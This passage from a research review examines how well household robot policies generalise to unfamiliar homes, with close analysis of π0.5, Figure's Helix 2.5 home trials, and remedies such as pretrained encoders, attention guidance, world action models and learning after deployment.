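| Pretrained, then kept fixed | 0.00 |
| Started from random weights | 0.03 |

So demonstrations from 32 places could adapt existing visual knowledge to the task but not replace it. A larger image network also helped (0.66, 0.81 and 0.90 for three sizes), but a larger action-generating network did not.

The study covers four short tasks, with a separate policy for each. A robot that tidies a bedroom has to perform dozens of movements like these in sequence.

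### Training in about a hundred homes

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence accept in *π0.5* that simple skills, such as opening drawers, may generalise if robot data is collected in more places. But they consider it infeasible to record enough robot data to cover the situations that can arise in a long household job like cleaning a kitchen.

They therefore varied the kind of data as well as the place. π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in real homes, but these supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The other 97.6% came from sources such as:

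- robots with fixed arms, both in homes and in laboratories
- pictures of a task in progress, labelled with the next step (for example, "pick up the pillow")
- web data, such as captions, questions about images, and the locations of objects in them

A second training phase specialised the model for household work with a mobile robot. The data for this phase included spoken instructions from people guiding a robot through a job step by step.

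The resulting robot could put dishes in a sink, hang up towels and make beds in homes that were not in its training data, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Black and colleagues say that earlier policies of this kind had mostly performed tasks lasting less than a minute in new environments, often with low success rates.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that π0.5 was trained on data from about 104 homes and came close to the performance of a comparison model trained directly in the test homes. This comparison is more useful than a success rate alone because it estimates how well the robot would do in a familiar home. If the two models perform about equally, most of the remaining failures must have some cause other than the new home. Rivière and Denain add that the robot often didn't succeed at the first try.

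The data from the 104 homes only partly explains π0.5's success. Black and colleagues conclude from their own comparisons that knowledge from the other sources was essential. Varied training also does not protect a model permanently. After further training on RoboTwin's standard demonstrations, π0.5 still failed most trials with a new starting pose.

### Thirty rented homes

In the largest home trial so far, Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, tested its own product. The company announced a model called Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026. Its founder, Adcock (2026), wrote that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robot was working in them "without any new training".

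"New" is an important word there. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of Figure's write-up, explains how the company trained the model:

1. Figure started from random weights and pretrained a model on Index, its large dataset of human behaviour.
2. It made three copies and trained each on data for one task: tidying toys, folding towels or making a bed. That data came from other places.
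3. It then fixed the three policies and used the same version of each in all 30 homes.

The test was therefore zero-shot for the homes and the objects but not for the tasks. It also used a separate policy for each of the three tasks.

Figure checked with an AI model, and then by hand, that the toys, towels and bedding in the trials did not appear in the task data. The robot used whatever beds, sofas and work surfaces were in each home. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bed, without trying to reproduce a fixed arrangement. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished everything:

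| Task | What the robot had to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Towels | fold four towels and put them in a basket | 3 minutes per towel |
| Bed | place two pillows and both top corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, with the duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

If a person had to step in for safety, the trial stopped and counted as a failure.

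Figure ran the same trials with a control policy that had the same design, task data and training settings but wasn't pretrained on Index. ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind, which would normally mean the people running or judging the trials didn't know which policy was in use.

| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
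| Towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the control's overall rate as 9%, but the counts come to 8.3%.

Chance in the trials can't explain the 48-point difference. If all 420 trials were independent, the standard error of the 56% figure would be about 2.4 points. Trials in the same home are not independent, but even if every trial in a home had the same outcome, the standard error would be only about 9 points. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because each result comes from a single trained version of the policy.

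### What an all-or-nothing score hides

A success rate of 8% suggests a robot that can hardly do anything, but the scoring exaggerates the contrast. The robot has to handle about 14 toys in a row, and one mistake fails the whole trial. If it handles each item correctly with the same probability, independently of the others, then

success per item = (success per trial)^(1/n)

where n is the number of items. Counting a bed as four items (two pillows and two corners of the duvet) gives these rough estimates:

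| Task | Items | Per item, without Index | Per item, with Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 14 | 81% | 94% |
| Towels | 4 | 54% | 89% |
| Bed | 4 | 58% | 91% |

The true rates are probably lower, because some homes must be harder than others, so failures will cluster in them. But by these estimates, a policy that puts away four toys out of five could still fail 95% of the toy trials. This may explain why toys had the lowest success rate, even though picking up a toy is presumably easier than folding a towel.

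By the same arithmetic, raising success per toy from 94% to 99% would raise success per trial from 40% to about 87%.

### What the control isolates

Since Index pretraining was the only intended difference between the two policies, it very likely caused the improvement. This is stronger evidence than most comparisons between robot models provide, because those models usually differ in many ways at once. But it leaves three questions unanswered.

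It is unclear whether the results came from more varied data or simply from more data, because Index adds both and Figure did not compare it with an equally large dataset recorded in a few places. Lin and colleagues made that kind of comparison, but only for short tasks.

The control is also a weak baseline because it started from random weights. In Lin and colleagues' study, a policy whose image network started that way scored 0.03, even with demonstrations from 32 places. Robot developers would normally start from a pretrained vision-language model, as Figure did with the previous version, Helix 02. The trial therefore shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not that recordings of human behaviour are better than pictures and text from the web.

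The size of the generalisation gap also can't be determined from the published figures, because all 420 trials took place in unseen homes. If the control would have succeeded in 10% of trials in the places where Figure collected the task data, it had almost no gap, and its problem was that it never learned the tasks. If it would have succeeded in 60% there, it learned the tasks but couldn't transfer them to new homes, and Index closed most of the gap.

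According to Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure compared Helix 2.5 in unseen homes with a Helix 02 policy that did the same task and had trained on data from the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data. This suggests that Helix 2.5 loses little by entering an unfamiliar home, but the evidence is indirect because the two models had different pretraining.

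Some familiarity may also have come from Index. Figure says that none of the three tasks makes up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, but that could still be many hours of recordings. Figure also says Index grows by about 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of a single day's recordings would be over 900 hours. The reported check for familiar objects covered the task data, not Index.

### The dispute over the 183 failures

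Two people in the industry criticised the results within days. GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes both arguments.

Tony Zhao is the chief executive of Sunday Robotics, which is developing a rival home robot. He pointed out that 237 successes out of 420 leave 183 failures, and wrote that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. People can't leave a robot unsupervised in a home with children, pets and breakable things if it only sometimes finishes the job.

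The control doesn't affect this argument, because the robot still failed 44% of the time, however much Index helped. Rivière and Denain suggest that a home robot would find a large market if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability, and Helix 2.5 is well short of that. But its failure rate doesn't show that unfamiliar homes were the problem, because some of the 183 failures, such as dropping a toy or running out of time, may also have happened in a home the robot knew.

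Sunday's model, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments in a test (99.1%). GeekPark warns against comparing this directly with Figure's towel result, because each of Sunday's trials involves a single garment, while each of Figure's involves four towels that must also end up in a basket. The number of items explains only a small part of the gap. At 99.1% per item, a robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, whereas Figure's Helix 2.5 succeeded in 62% of trials. Differences in the robots, fabrics and settings could all have contributed to the rest.

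Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon who now develops humanoid systems, went further and read Figure's success rates as proof that imitation learning doesn't generalise, though he welcomed the company's decision to publish them. By his standard, a system generalises if it still works every time when it moves to a new place.

Hardly anything generalises by that standard. Lin and colleagues' policies, with around 90% success in new places, would fail it, as would the people who took the Room-to-Room navigation test. The standard is reasonable for a product, but it combines two properties that this research is meant to separate.

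The control also counts against his conclusion. Both policies learned the three tasks by imitating the same task data, yet one succeeded almost seven times as often as the other in the same homes. If imitation were the obstacle, earlier experience of human behaviour should not have made such a difference. The results better fit a narrower version of his claim, that a policy trained only by imitating a limited set of task demonstrations rarely completes a long job in a new home. The planted-cue experiments and the tests for memorised movements also support this version.

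Ensslen could still be right about the limits of the approach. Pretraining on more human behaviour may work by making fewer situations unfamiliar, in which case the robot would keep failing in those that remain unfamiliar. The trial can't show whether this is true, because Figure didn't rank the homes by how much they differed from the training data. The robot succeeded at least once in every home, but GeekPark's reporter thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats.

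### A curve for prediction error

Figure bases its case for the future on a second experiment. The company pretrained four models on parts of Index, each part twice the size of the one before, and kept the model size and the later training the same. The error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly with every doubling. A curve fitted to the three models with the least pretraining data predicted the error of the fourth to within 0.54% of the total change across the four.

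Figure calls this the first scaling law for transfer from humans to humanoid robots. The curve plots prediction error, and the reported home trials compare only two conditions, with Index and without it, which are too few to show whether success in homes follows the same curve. If it did, the company could estimate how much data it needs to get from 56% to 90%.

Prediction error is probably not a reliable substitute for measuring success. Lin and colleagues decided against using it in their study because it often didn't correlate with how well the robot performed. De Haan and colleagues' Pong player had a lower error on recorded actions but a worse score in the game. Errors also compound during a long task, so the same improvement in prediction may help a lot in one task and very little in another.

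The curve is still evidence that the model had more to learn from Index. Tencent Technology reports that Figure itself says general-purpose humanoid robots remain an unsolved problem.

In one project, a large amount of human video did not by itself remove the generalisation gap. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 50,000 hours of first-person human video and then trained further on robot data. On the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, the model succeeded in 92.1% of trials in clean scenes and 68.9% in randomised ones, a gap of 23 points. The gap might have been larger without the video.

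### Who checks the results

The success rates for Helix 2.5 come from Figure, which chose the homes, ran the trials and judged the outcomes. The company also has a large financial stake in the results, since it has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for training. In its favour, it published the counts for both the control and the finished model, along with about four hours of video from the homes. It also scored the trials strictly, which produced lower results than partial credit would have.

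Independent tests of robots are rare. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post, gives cost as one reason. An evaluator needs either a large simulation or real hardware, and someone has to put everything back in place after every trial. RoboArena spreads this work among volunteers, who run pairs of policies and compare them. The post reports that some volunteer teams often didn't complete all their assigned evaluations, and discusses this as a form of benchmark hacking.

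### Where robots already work

The Helix 2.5 trial was unusual, judging by a review that Rivière and Denain published seven months earlier. They judged robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, and found that most demonstrations showed a robot trained for one task in one setting. They advise that transfer "should not be assumed" unless it is explicitly shown. Among the household tasks, only folding laundry and tidying a bedroom had good evidence of transfer to new homes and objects, and in both cases it came from Physical Intelligence. The review also included Figure's robot, which tidied around a sofa in what looked like a controlled setting.

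Robot navigation is much more advanced than manipulation. Robots already deliver food in several cities, carry goods around warehouses and inspect underwater pipelines commercially. Rivière and Denain explain that small errors matter less in navigation. A robot that is 10 centimetres off course can still cross a room, but the same error makes it miss a glass it is reaching for.

This commercial success is not evidence that navigation robots generalise to any building. The delivery robots work in small geographic zones. Rivière and Denain note that indoor robots mostly work in fixed, mapped environments, and that their transfer to new buildings is largely untested. The two navigation systems that Wang, Sheng and colleagues tested also struggled in unfamiliar real places.

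Manipulation robots can also be very reliable when the setting hardly changes. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain said that warehouse robots pick items with over 99% reliability. DYNA Robotics reports that its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed a quality check. Those towels were uniform, whereas Helix 2.5 had to fold unfamiliar towels on whatever surface each home had. A laundry company can standardise its towels and tables to suit a robot, which few people would do at home.

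Even the best home trials leave out some kinds of change. Rivière and Denain point out that a new kitchen may be easier for a robot than a familiar one in an unfamiliar state, such as with dried food on the plates or a nearly full dishwasher. When they wrote, nobody had tested robots on those variations.

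## Remedies that change what the agent sees or how it plans

Repainting tiles and recording in more homes both change the demonstrations. Builders can instead keep the same demonstrations and change the network that processes the robot's images, which parts of an image the robot relies on, how it chooses actions, or what it learns once in use.

### Pretrained visual features

A policy trained from scratch has to learn to extract useful features from images using only its demonstrations, whereas a pretrained encoder such as DINOv2 has already learned to do this from other images. If a mug on a white counter in one kitchen produces nearly the same features as it does on a grey counter in another, the policy gets nearly the same input and can produce the same movement.

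In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2022), Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot finger that had to reach or push a cube. They pretrained 240 encoders, each of which reduced an image to 10 numbers, on images with eight cube colours. They then kept the encoders fixed and trained 11,520 policies by reinforcement learning, using only four of the colours.

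The tests used the other four colours, as well as colours absent even from the encoders' training data, a sphere instead of a cube, and a real version of the robot. Many policies performed well, and some worked on the real robot without domain randomisation or further training.

Träuble and colleagues also found a test for choosing an encoder. They trained a small network to work out the cube's position and other properties from the encoder's 10 numbers, and measured its errors on unfamiliar images. Encoders that gave smaller errors reliably led to policies that generalised better, and the test takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a reaching policy. But the scene was always one finger and one object in a bowl, which is far simpler than a kitchen.

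Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, compared encoders on a real arm with four tasks, such as putting cans in a bin. They trained the same kind of policy on top of each encoder, with 50 demonstrations per task, and kept the encoders fixed. The table shows success rates for four of the encoders, with 48 trials per figure:

| Encoder | New stray objects | New textures |
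|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 6% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 10% |
| DINOSAUR* | 27% | 29% |
| DINOSAUR-Rob* | 37% | 44% |

DINOSAUR* groups DINOv2's features into ten "slots" that compete for parts of the image. Ideally, one slot represents the target and another the gripper. Both encoders use the same underlying network, so the grouping probably explains most of the improvement over DINOv2. DINOSAUR-Rob*, which learned its grouping from robot videos, succeeded in 56% of trials in the familiar setting, so even the best encoder left a gap of about 15 points.

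A stray object can end up in the same slot as the target when there are too few slots. In simulation, success with stray objects rose from 34% with four slots to 60% with twenty. But success in familiar scenes fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with twenty.

DINOv2 can still be a good starting point despite its low scores. Lin and colleagues' water-pouring policy also used it, and failed only when they kept the network fixed. Fixing the encoders isolates the effect of their features, but it rules out fine-tuning, which is one of the best ways to use them.

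Better features mainly help with changes in appearance, as the semantic features did in navigation. Neither study tested new camera positions.

### Directing attention to the relevant region

Even with good features, a policy can base its actions on the background. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, try to prevent this during fine-tuning. Their method, AFP, works as follows:

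1. People mark the robot and the task's objects in recorded episodes.
2. A small network learns to predict such masks from an image and an instruction. Its values are near 1 in relevant regions and near 0 elsewhere.
3. Fine-tuning penalises the policy when its attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image, differs from the mask.

The loss is

loss = action loss + λ × average of ‖attention − mask‖²

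where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the attention and the mask are each scaled to sum to 1. After training, the robot receives the whole image and no longer needs the mask network.

The table gives average success rates for π0.5 over eight simulated tasks and five real ones. Each real-robot figure comes from 150 trials.

| Training | Familiar scenes | New distractions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, ordinary fine-tuning | 83% | 41% |
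| Simulation, with AFP | 88% | 71% |
| Real robot, ordinary fine-tuning | 60% | 27% |
| Real robot, with AFP | 69% | 53% |

On the real robot, the gap fell from 33 points to 15. Both cases used the same demonstrations, so this is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning had left π0.5 relying on irrelevant parts of the scene. Sun and colleagues also report that the policy's attention matched human-drawn masks much better after training with AFP, but this is weaker evidence because the training directly rewarded that match. The distractions were stray objects and, in one task, an open cabinet door, so the results don't show whether AFP helps when the camera moves.

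The mask may also leave out something important. Suppose it includes the mug, the shelf and the gripper, but not a kettle between them. The kettle still appears in the policy's input, but the policy has learned to give little weight to regions outside the mask, so the arm may hit it. A method that blacked out those regions at test time would be worse, because the policy could not detect the kettle.

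As a partial safeguard, when the attention penalty pulls the network toward worse actions, AFP removes the conflicting part of the update. This happened in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps. But the safeguard works only if the demonstrations show that a region matters. If nobody recorded the arm going around a kettle, ignoring kettles causes no conflict during training. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that AFP may fail when it is unclear what is relevant, when objects are largely hidden, or when a scene differs from those that people annotated.

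### Predicting video before acting

A world action model starts from a network trained to generate video instead of a vision-language model. The hope is that video teaches the network how things move, so that it needs less robot data. Write h for the current observation, h′ for the next one and a for the action. A VLA learns p(a | h). Some world action models split the problem into two steps:

p(h′ | h) × p(a | h, h′)

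They first predict what should happen next, then work out which action would bring it about. Others predict both together.

On RoboTwin 2.0, Zhang and colleagues applied the same changes to VLAs and world action models. These are the success rates for π0.5 and for LingBot-VA, a world action model:

| What changed | π0.5 | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4% | 92.1% |
| Lighting | 49.6% | 89.0% |
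| Stray objects | 56.8% | 87.9% |
| Sensor noise | 64.9% | 80.9% |
| Background | 71.7% | 91.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 74.4% | 87.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 27.6% | 36.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 45.6% | 28.9% |
| Average of the seven changes | 55.8% | 71.6% |

LingBot-VA did much better than π0.5 overall, but it was already 14 points ahead when nothing had changed. Its score fell by about 20 points on average, compared with 23 for π0.5, so the two generalisation gaps are similar. The models differ more in which changes they handle badly. New lighting lowered LingBot-VA's score by 3 points and π0.5's by 29, while moving the camera lowered LingBot-VA's by 63 and π0.5's by 33.

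The ranking reverses on LIBERO-Plus, where *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists LingBot-VA at 69.5% and π0.5 at 85.7%. LingBot-VA succeeded in only 53.1% of the LIBERO-Plus trials with new backgrounds, although new backgrounds hardly affected it on RoboTwin. The models had different training data, so neither benchmark isolates the effect of video prediction.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, make a somewhat cleaner comparison of StarVLA, a VLA, and Fast-WAM, a world action model, neither of which was pretrained on robot data. Fast-WAM did better on standard LIBERO, but on LIBERO-Plus it scored 51.5% to StarVLA's 74.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting future frames gives the model more to learn from in familiar scenes, but that errors build up from frame to frame in unfamiliar ones. In support, they cite ImageWAM, which predicts a single future frame and scored 83.1%, also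 without robot pretraining. That result also means world action models aren't necessarily less robust than VLAs. Wang and colleagues conclude that enough varied training data can make up for the weaknesses of either design.

Pretrained features may also help. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) tested a world action model that used only the image features of its video generator. It scored 94.3% with new lighting but 51.2% with new viewpoints. Versions with added general-purpose features averaged 82.2% across the changes, compared with 80.0% for versions with added specialised features.

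Generating video also takes time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 needed 63 milliseconds to produce a sequence of actions, while LingBot-VA needed 5.2 seconds with its RoboTwin settings, during which objects can move. Its faster settings for real robots take 0.48 seconds, but the robustness scores above don't apply to those settings.

### A general model that calls movement skills

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, ask whether a robot needs a VLA at all. Their system, from Stanford and Caltech, lets OpenAI's GPT Astra, a general vision-language model, control a humanoid robot through a small library of skills:

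1. The robot explores the room, recording video, distances and its own position from viewpoints that GPT Astra chooses.
2. GPT Astra builds a three-dimensional simulation of the room from these recordings.
3. Given a task, it chooses a skill and a target. The skills include walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer.
4. It uses the outcome to choose the next step, which may be another attempt.

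Huh and colleagues demonstrated two tasks in a kitchen that was not in the system's training data, though the robot explored the room first. In the first task, it gathered coffee bags and threw away spoiled cartons. In the second, it fetched medicine from a drawer that was out of view and discarded a carton. The demonstrations have no reported trial count or success rate, so they show that the robot can do these tasks but not how reliably.

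This approach should help most with new layouts and new instructions, because the general model decides what to do and remembers where things are. *MESA* provides some measured support for the first part of this, as a general-purpose model from the same company did much better than π0.5 with new kinds of object.

The remaining failures are largely in the skill library. HomeBody's drawer skill lines up the hand with the handle, hooks it and walks backwards, so it would fail on a drawer without a handle, however good the plan. A thick-handled mug can still slip from the gripper, and if no skill can turn on a tap, GPT Astra can only make plans that avoid that step. The map can also cause failures, since someone may move the medicine after the robot has explored.

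*EmbodiedBrain* (2026) describes a similar system on the same type of humanoid. The robot found a bed, walked to a fruit and vegetable area, and returned to the bed after researchers switched off some of the lights. This is again a demonstration of one task, which involved walking but no handling of objects.

Letting the planner learn while the movement policy stays fixed isn't always enough. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) used simulation to test a system that updated only its memory. In one comparison, its success rate fell from 61% during deployment to 6% on held-out trials. This seems to be an extreme case, because the system averaged 63% to 69% across ten tasks late in deployment.

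### Learning after deployment

A robot can also keep learning from its own attempts. Most such research improves a robot at the task it is practising, which doesn't show whether it gets better elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) measured improvement both on the practised task and elsewhere.

They started with π0.5 in simulated homes, where it had to pick up a named object and succeeded in about 30% of trials on the training tasks. It then practised on between 1 and 144 tasks, each pairing an object with a scene. There were ten rounds, with 20 attempts per task in each round. They compared three ways of learning from the attempts:

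- **Imitating successes:** the policy trains on its own successful attempts.
- **Choosing the best of 32:** the policy stays the same, but it proposes 32 action sequences, and the robot carries out the one for which a critic predicts the most reward.
- **Training towards the critic:** the policy itself learns to produce actions that the critic rates highly.

Practising on a single task made the policy worse at handling objects it had not practised on. When it practised on more tasks, the two methods that use a critic began to generalise, raising success by up to 58 points in unseen scenes and up to 39 points with unseen objects. Imitating successful attempts helped much less.

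The type of variety also mattered. Practising with one object in 16 scenes hardly helped with new objects, while practising with many objects helped with both new objects and new scenes. Korniak and colleagues explain that a new object often needs a new grasp, whereas a new scene mostly just looks different. Practice can therefore teach the agent to move differently when the task requires it, which better features or attention alone can't do.

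Training towards the critic can also make a policy worse at some tasks. It improved the grasping of forks, but success with wine bottles was only 12% after practice on 144 tasks, well below the original policy. Choosing the best of 32 candidates reached 44% on the same bottles. On LIBERO, where the tasks differ more from one another, more practice tasks reduced forgetting but didn't produce the same improvement on unseen tasks.

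Repeating these experiments on real robots would take a lot of time and labour. Practising 144 tasks takes 28,800 attempts, or 480 robot-hours if each attempt lasts a minute, and someone has to put the objects back between attempts. The policy also needs to succeed sometimes at the start, or it has no successes to learn from.

Real robots have learned in this way, but the published tests measure reliability at known tasks, not performance in new homes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pooled the attempts of up to 96 robots. When a robot failed, a program searched for similar moments in successful attempts, and the policy trained more often on those. On two robots that had not contributed data, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% average success on eight tasks after 16 robots had learned from their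 own attempts and from human corrections.

### What the robot needs in a new home

Unlike one-demonstration adaptation, none of the five remedies requires a demonstration from the new home, though they differ in what else they need there. HomeBody is the only one shown in an unseen real kitchen, but it has the weakest evidence of the five. The controlled comparisons mostly used altered scenes or simulated homes.

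| Remedy | Needed at test time | Main changes it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features | nothing extra | appearance | controlled comparisons, in simulation and on real robots |
| AFP | nothing extra | stray objects | controlled comparison with the same model and demonstrations |
| World action models | more computation, at least 4.8 times π0.5's time per prediction in Zhang and colleagues' tests | lighting and stray objects, with mixed results elsewhere | same changes for every model, but different training data |
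| General model with skills | exploration, a map, a large model and skills that work there | layout and instructions | demonstration of two tasks in one kitchen |
| Learning after deployment | nothing extra, or a critic and 32 candidate action sequences | new scenes and objects | controlled comparison in simulation; real-robot tests without new homes |
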